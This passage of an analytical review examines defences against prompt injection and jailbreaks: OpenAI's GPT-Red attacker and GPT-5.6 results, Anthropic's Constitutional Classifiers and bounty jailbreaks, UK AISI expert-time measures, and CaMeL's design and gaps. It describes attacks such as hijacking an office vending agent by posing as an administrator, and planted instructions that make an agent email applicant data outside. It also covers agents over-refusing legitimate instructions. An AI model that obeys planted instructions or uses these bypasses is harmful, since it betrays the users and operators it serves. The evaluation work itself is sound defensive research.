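OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally and set GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, an older model that had also been in the competition. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Part of that advantage comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without such testing and much better with it. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find classes of attack that it would never consider.

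GPT-Red has also successfully attacked an AI agent in daily use. The agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real machine by posing as an administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system.

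### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, and the results depend heavily on where the attacks came from.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios, new attacks | GPT-Red, rehearsing against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted just over 50% to 89% |
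| Competition attacks, replayed | People attacking older models | Resisted 100%, after one correction |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An OpenAI attacker specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Direct injections in environments kept out of training | GPT-Red | About 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

In the repeated competition exercise, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its success rate fell with every release. TechRepublic, citing OpenAI's August update, reports rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6 of 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because they are averages over attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker with 50 independent attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once about 85%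 of the time, or far less often if a few weak scenarios account for most of the successes.

GPT-5.6 did worst on attacks and domains kept out of this part of its training, and on some of these tests it still failed against nearly half of the attacks. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose by saving the strongest attacks for testing, withholding one dataset from each domain and excluding agentic coding entirely. Some of the failures may also be grading errors, which OpenAI says can prevent any model from reaching a perfect score. Still, the spread in results suggests that the model's resistance carries over only partly to new tasks and stronger attacks.

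In the replayed human attacks, the grader counted one success against GPT-5.6, but a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. Such corrections can only raise the model's score unless someone also checks the cases the grader passed. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people had written these attacks against older models. For example, when Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against Claude Opus 4.5, only 2.5% worked, yet people attacking that model directly had succeeded in 13 scenarios.

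Older lists of attacks no longer distinguish the models. In its August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 1.000 on known attacks through connected services such as email. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored 1.000, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that in the original GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 1.000 on this test but 0.910 on attacks through function calls, which agents use to operate other software.

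**Direct injections.** The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the largest improvement OpenAI reports, but it applies to one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. A single failure rate for direct injection would be misleading, because GPT-5.6 failed against 4.1% of the attacks that imitate its reasoning and 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks (last two rows of the table).

OpenAI's headline figure of "6x fewer failures" refers to its hardest benchmark of direct injections, so it does not measure how often a malicious email hijacks an agent. The earlier model failed about 0.3% of the time if that benchmark is the one with the 0.05% rate, or about 25% of the time if it consists of the attacks that imitate reasoning.

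Ordinary code can judge most direct injections, for example by checking whether the model revealed a secret number. This avoids many of the errors that language models make as judges, but models related to GPT-Red learned to exploit the code too. One group of attacks uses unusual requests to make the model violate the literal wording of a poorly written rule. To resist these, the model has to guess, in part, what the code will accept.

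**False refusals.** OpenAI designed tests for requests that a model should not refuse, and it says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities are unaffected, but it publishes no false refusal rates. The claim is plausible because the defender earned its reward in training only by completing the user's task. But an agent that has learned to distrust instructions in files could also ignore legitimate ones, such as software setup notes, and only a measured rate would show how often this happens.

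All of these tests leave out the filters and monitoring around the model, which OpenAI says makes attacks look more successful than they would be against the real product. But OpenAI also ran the tests with GPT-5.6 set to reason at length before acting. Its August card uses the lowest reasoning settings for safety tests because, it says, these cover the vast majority of ChatGPT use. Longer reasoning may help a model notice an attack. In the competition replay, attacks worked 30% of the time on the version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 that reasons first and 35% on the version that does not. GPT-5.6 at its quickest setting may therefore be easier to hijack than these tests suggest.

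### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red?

OpenAI ran one properly controlled experiment, on a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. It trained this model against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the ability to rehearse, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The model improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the third. This is good evidence that training against an attacker that learns works better than training against a fixed one. But the experiment covered only direct injections, and it compared kinds of attacker with each other, so it cannot show how much GPT-Red contributed to GPT-5.6.

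To isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would need a second GPT-5.6 trained the same way but without them, and it reports no such model. Cost is a likely reason, although OpenAI could have repeated only the final stage of training from the same starting point, once with the attacks and once without. Its published comparisons are with earlier releases, which differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways. Most of those releases also involved automated red teaming. OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or GPT-5.3, according to its blog post. The steady decline from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 therefore combines the effect of stronger attackers with the effects of everything else that changed between releases.

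The competition gives some reason to doubt that greater capability alone makes newer models harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with its score on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

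OpenAI's jailbreak results also suggest that general progress alone does not explain the gains on prompt injection. If it did, resistance to jailbreaks might have risen too, but the August versions of GPT-5.6 resisted them about as well as their recent predecessors did. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks. This evidence is weak, because the tests used different versions of the model at lower reasoning settings and OpenAI calls the results directional. Still, the jailbreak results, the controlled experiment and the very large gain on one specific class of attack together make it likely that training on automated attacks caused a substantial part of the improvement.

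The size of the improvement is harder to trust, because OpenAI's attacker supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. In the direct tests, five of the six benchmarks came from GPT-Red or related attackers. The sixth, Tensor Trust, uses attacks that people wrote for an online game. OpenAI acknowledges that the machine-written benchmarks are closer to the model's training data.

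The order of training also favours the defender. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had already finished training and did not train against GPT-5.6. It could still practise against the new model during the tests, so its attacks were partly adaptive. But the tests took place just after the defender had trained, when the attacker's success rate is usually at a low point. OpenAI could check this by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the tests. The lead author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that broke 12 published defences by adapting to them, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

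### Attackers that generalise poorly or repeat themselves

A defender trained on automated attacks can learn only from the attacks the attacker finds. Two smaller studies suggest that trained attackers may find a narrower range of attacks than their success rates imply.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at NVIDIA trained a small open model to attack other models. They trained it on some harmful goals and held others back for testing. Its attacks succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, up from 34% before training, and 29% of the time on the held-out goals, up from 21%.

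The drop from 85% to 29% exaggerates how poorly the attacker's skill transfers to new goals, because different judges scored the two sets. A language model judged the familiar goals, while stricter, rule-based programs judged most of the new ones. For a few new goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the automatic instructions to the attacker no longer matched what the judge was checking. Comparing each result with its own baseline is safer. Training added 51 percentage points on familiar goals and about 8 on new ones. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the new goals, a gain of 17 points, so some of the skill transferred, though much of it did not.

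GPT-Red is far larger and trained on many more kinds of task, and it seems to generalise better. The competition scenarios and the vending machine were both new to it. OpenAI also had it attack a coding agent in ten new scenarios involving data theft. It matched ordinary GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of attacks changes during training. Tava, who works at Microsoft, trained an attacker and a single defender together, both small open models, and had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests at regular intervals. A program converted every attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar wording and content lay close together. If d(b, u) is the average distance between the attacks on request b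 after u updates, the share of the original variety that remains is

retention(u) = [ sum of d(b, u) over all requests ] / [ sum of d(b, 0) over all requests ]

After 24 updates, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The attacker drew on a narrower range of ideas as it improved. Attacks framed as fiction or as a hypothetical case rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end.

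Some of this loss occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. There was no comparison run to show whether training the two models together caused the loss of variety. In two of the three runs variety rose at first, so stopping earlier could have led to the opposite conclusion.

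The result does match what OpenAI saw when it used a single defender. OpenAI's remedy of training GPT-Red against many defenders is sensible, but there is little evidence that it worked. The evidence consists of the early test, in which attacks on one defender did not always work on others, and OpenAI's own judgment that GPT-Red's output was very diverse. A measure for GPT-Red like Tava's retention score would be more convincing, especially if it covered the attacks used to train GPT-5.6.

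Human attackers are a useful check on these blind spots, and they have succeeded before against models prepared to resist them. The 2025 competition included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. It was one of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), which Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. Earlier in 2025, Google had also published an account of its work on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection. OpenAI groups that account with previous studies that used an untrained attacker or trained one on narrow goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but the competition didn't test an undefended version, so the ranking cannot show how much Google's work had helped. In the replay of the competition's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5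 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. People could then attack GPT-5.6 or its successors directly, using methods that GPT-Red may never have tried.

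## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a model

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the filters that surround it in the real product. Anthropic has tested such filters directly. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers and has built two generations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

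Both generations aim to block universal jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers about nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works on one question is therefore much less dangerous than one that works on most.

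### How the first filters worked

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turned this list into filters in four steps.

1. A language model with no safety training wrote requests in every category on the list, along with answers to them.
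2. Programs multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks. This is automated red teaming, used here to train a filter instead of the model behind it.
4. Anthropic trained two further language models on all of this, plus a pool of harmless material to limit false refusals.

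The two trained models are an input filter, which reads the user's prompt, and an output filter, which reads the answer while Claude is writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

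### The fall from 86% to 4.4%

The main figures come from Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of about 95% and an absolute reduction of 81.6 percentage points. The paper gives the rate with filters as "less than 5%".

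The prompts were disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. That is sensible in a test of filters, but it helps explain why the starting rate is so high. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from the training data, including some designed to get past filters. Tuning and testing were not fully separate, because they chose the filters' thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks in their dataset each setting caught. With only two thresholds to adjust, this probably improved the result only slightly. A larger weakness is that nobody revised the prompts after seeing how the finished filters responded.

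Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of prompts that people had written while attacking an early prototype. This test shows what each layer contributed.

| Protection | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The drop from 14% to 0.5% is a relative reduction of 96%, almost the same as in the automated test, but an absolute reduction of only 13.5 points. The starting rate is low because many participants had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the filters that even an unprotected model gave them little useful information. On these prompts, the input filter made the most difference and safety training alone made little.

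### The bounty programme and the public demonstration

Those prompts came from a bounty programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the answer.

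Simon Willison, a programmer, objected on his blog in February 2025 that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The bounty programme found nine jailbreaks that answered more than six questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. At full detail, no reported jailbreak answered more than five. The grading may have been too generous, since a language model awarded the points and some participants raised their scores by getting very long answers.

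The more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how a product would perform. Anthropic then built filters that refused far less traffic, and these later filters reduced jailbreak success to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic put the improved filters online for a week and invited anyone to attack them. The demonstration attracted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Over the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. (Its 2026 post on the second generation attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program", but the 2025 post is clear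 that it came from the demonstration.)

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier for participants than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a real product it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker would have more than a week. The demonstration was a harder test for the filters than the 10,000 prompts because participants could keep adapting. The filters delayed a universal jailbreak but did not prevent it.

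### Judging the whole exchange

Further red teaming showed that the remaining weaknesses came from the design. The input filter read only the prompt and the output filter read only the answer, so an attacker could get past both if the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. Training each filter more on its own half would not have solved this, so Anthropic replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt.

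When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore receive worse answers. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the separate filters because a larger model now had to read every answer. Anthropic reduced the computing needed with a cascade, in which a first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more computing per exchange. In the first version, the first stage was a language model about a third of the size of the second. It passed on about 10% of traffic but accounted for 77% of the total computing because it checked every exchange.

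The final version replaces this first stage with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it processes text. The probe therefore adds almost no computation.

1. The probe gives the exchange a running score as Claude writes. It averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of real traffic this happened to about 5.5% of exchanges.
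3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refused 0.05% of traffic that month, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe had flagged. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying many users.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, mainly by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that paid red-teamers found. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

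| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

### Is the exchange classifier 2.2 times better?

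Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate filters. The counts in the table give 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the separate filters and 0.0088 for the exchange classifier, a ratio of about 2.1. This rounding difference is unimportant, but a count of two vulnerabilities is very small.

Suppose the two designs were equally good. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance that at most two did is

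P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

If the new design were no better, a split at least this favourable would still arise about one time in four. For the final system, with one vulnerability against 13, the figure is about 15%. The three newer designs pooled together give stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a rate 2.3 times lower than that of the separate filters, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one person who finds a good method may report several variants of it.

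The designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate filters and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the earlier paper had found that the filters contribute much more protection than the model does. The table of layers above supports their view. If the difference did matter, it could have put the exchange classifier at a disadvantage, because a more capable model can understand more elaborately disguised requests.

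Cunningham and colleagues controlled for refusal rate by setting both designs to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the exchange classifier could not do better simply by refusing more. But Anthropic changed the bounty programme for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants examples with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries against a fixed credit. The examples should make attackers more effective. Free queries could lower the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system any stronger, because people send more of them.

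The results for universal jailbreaks agree with the counts. Against the separate filters, red-teamers found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none on the final system in about 1,700 hours.

The results for the cascade of two classifiers are less clear. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes this version as the production system and reports that no attack got answers to all eight questions comparable to those of an undefended model. But a footnote in the full paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has had less testing than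 the cascade, and a similar team might also succeed against it.

### The cost in refusals and computing

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much filters covering only chemical weapons increased refusals over an unfiltered model. That was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries flagged by the new system, whose filters cover all four kinds of weapon.

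The reduction in refusals can also be measured from two other baselines. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the final system's rate is 97% lower. Cunningham and colleagues later built their own version of the separate filters, which refused 0.073%, and the final system's rate is 32% lower than that. The 32% is the fairest estimate of what the new design achieved, because the same team built both systems and measured both on production traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs but needs far less compute.

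Few queries are now refused. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, and some of those may be correct. But the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Chemistry students will probably have their queries refused much more often than average.

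The clearest improvement is that the filters use less computing, which makes them easier to keep on for every user. The first filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Anthropic says the new system adds about 1%. Some of the saving came from better engineering and newer models. The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, and the updated second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction. The probe then reduced computing by a further factor of eight.

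### What multiplying layers assumes

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10) get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a style that none of the layers can recognise. Each layer can still miss 10% overall, if it also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three becomes

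0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or 5%

This is fifty times the first answer, although testing each layer by itself would give the same results in both cases. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help. An attacker who finds the blind spot will succeed far more than 5% of the time.

Testers can multiply the layers' failure rates if they measure each layer on the attacks that got past the layers before it. In the test on the bounty prompts, 14% of attacks beat the safety training, the input filter let through one in seven of those, and the output filter let through a quarter of what remained. Multiplying these rates gives the measured 0.5%, whether or not the layers are independent. But the result holds only for those prompts, and an attacker who adapts will change all three rates.

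Sharma and colleagues also assume that steps are independent in a rough model they use to estimate real-world danger. They give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of making a weapon. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative and acknowledge the assumption of independence. A universal jailbreak would violate it, since an attack that works at one step would probably work at the others.

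Cunningham and colleagues tested whether their components catch different things. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming with the probe and two separate classifiers of different sizes. The two classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also reduced attack success substantially, while combining the two classifiers brought only a modest gain. This makes sense because the classifiers read only the text, while the probe uses Claude's internal processing.

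This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it does not show that the components fail independently. All three were trained on much the same examples, so they may miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and larger classifier. The attacks were also old, and none had been written against the combined system.

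In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it cannot catch attacks the probe misses. An attacker therefore has to get past only one stage, rather than both as when two filters can each block an attack. If the first stage missed 2% of attacks and the second missed 10% of those it received, the system would miss 2% + 98% × 10%, or 11.8%. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive. For the earlier cascade, Anthropic set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

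### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

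A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claim is too broad, because the comparison covers only two systems and one topic, biological misuse. The first system also took only 10 minutes to break because a publicly known attack worked on it, while the second required a new attack. If someone published the new attack, others might break the second system in minutes too, unless its developer had fixed the weakness.

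Progress on other topics has been slower. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the gap is that developers aim some filters at particular dangers, and a filter trained to recognise weapons questions will not stop a request for help with fraud. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break. Anyone who runs such a model can leave the filters out.

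Expert time has advantages over a success rate because it does not depend on which prompts someone chose to test, and it relates to how many people could carry out the attack, which matters to defenders. Anthropic defends its safeguards partly in these terms, writing in a 2025 report that they substantially increase the time and skill an attacker needs. But the measure leaves out the work that machines do and depends on who the experts are, and a single attempt on each system does not show how much the time would vary between teams.

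That omission matters more as attacks become automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave a forbidden answer. With tools like these, an unchanged system that took seven hours to break in 2025 could take far less expert time a year later. Reports of expert hours should therefore also include the computing used, as OpenAI does for its automated search for jailbreaks.

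The institute's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 covered hacking instead of biology. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. This took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). That is close to the seven hours for biological misuse in 2025, but the topics and systems differ, so the comparison does not show whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

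## CaMeL: limiting what a misled agent can do

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", restricts what an agent can do after a model has read malicious content, even if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic's filters, by contrast, must detect an attack to stop it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It leaves the language models unchanged and surrounds them with ordinary software. It defends only against prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

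CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the programmer who criticised Anthropic's bounty programme, to split an agent into two models. One model can act but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but cannot act. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes the new system and the flaw it corrects in his design.

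### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the meeting notes to the person named in a contact file.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python:

```
notes   = read_file("notes.txt")
contact = read_file("contact.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", contact)
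send_email(recipient=address, attachment=notes)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It opens the files and stores their contents where the planning model cannot see them.
3. At the third line, the interpreter passes the contact file to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the tags of the contact file.
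5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a rule written for that tool. The rule checks the tags and allows or refuses the action, or the system asks the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the contact file telling the agent to forward the user's inbox and then delete it. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also chooses the next action, so it may follow the instruction. In CaMeL, the line may still mislead the model that reads it, but that model has no tool for forwarding or deleting anything, and the plan contains no such step.

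The attacker can still trick the reader into returning a different address. Willison's design had this flaw, so the agent would follow the right plan but send the notes to the attacker. With the tags, a rule can block this, for example by preventing private notes from being sent to any address taken from a file that outsiders can edit.

But that rule would also block the legitimate request, since the user wants the address to come from the file. Whoever writes the rules must decide whether to refuse such requests, trust the file or ask the user each time.

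### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a follow-up with one of CaMeL's original authors, define the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow paths already in its plan, and that the plan depends only on trusted information. If u is the trusted input and d is all the untrusted material the agent reads, then

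for every d, actions(u, d) ∈ paths(plan(u))

Untrusted material can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. The interpreter also checks every tool call, including the values the call uses, against the rules.

Both parts depend on assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, because a user who pastes in a malicious prompt will get a malicious plan. The tool descriptions and any tool output the designer has marked as trusted must also be trustworthy. The interpreter must track the tags correctly, and the rules must prohibit the right actions.

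The guarantee does not cover what the reader writes. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, text planted in the page can make the summary false. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security start-up, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that the summary could also repeat a planted instruction, which the user might then follow. CaMeL doesn't check answers for hallucinations either.

Badly written rules are another weakness, because the interpreter enforces them as strictly as good ones. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the rules. They also mention user fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval start accepting every request.

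Some harmful sequences of tool calls also break no individual rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks one call at a time, so its rules cannot naturally express a requirement about a whole job, such as closing every security ticket the agent opens. Their extension checks the complete plan before it runs, but may reject some safe plans.

Control-flow integrity also gives little protection if the plan is too broad. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL, with its rules switched off, on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the plan included every action the agent could take, and whoever controlled the file could choose among them. Planted attacks succeeded in two runs.

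In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the agent takes a branch that suits the attacker. Rules help less here because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks, but their own attacks got past both.

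### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's interpreter. When a step that depends on a secret changes a variable, the interpreter marks that variable as secret. If the secret causes the program to skip the step, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also reruns failed plans, and each run can reveal one yes-or-no fact through whether a rule blocked it. The interpreter can also treat an untrusted value as trusted when it is put inside a longer piece of text.

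The leaks through skipped steps and reruns require a plan that happens to have the right structure, since an attacker doesn't write the plan. The fault in how CaMeL handles values inserted into text is probably the most serious, because programs insert values into text all the time. Garby and colleagues have a rival system to promote, but Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that their own version of CaMeL inherits the problem with skipped steps. There is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound, and the original CaMeL paper called for work on one.

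The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database, and another sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary, which carried this instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent trusts the requests it receives, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' data to that address.

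The group had departed from its plan even though each agent had kept to its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of such agents that uses an untrusted tool. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

### A guarantee compared with a measured rate

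Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the set of simulated environments in which CAISI tried its new attacks. The original version combines 97 ordinary tasks with planted attacks to make 629 test cases. *AgentDojo* (2024), which has the same lead author as the CaMeL paper, describes its attacks as relatively simple.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They gave the interpreter no rules to enforce, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

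| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
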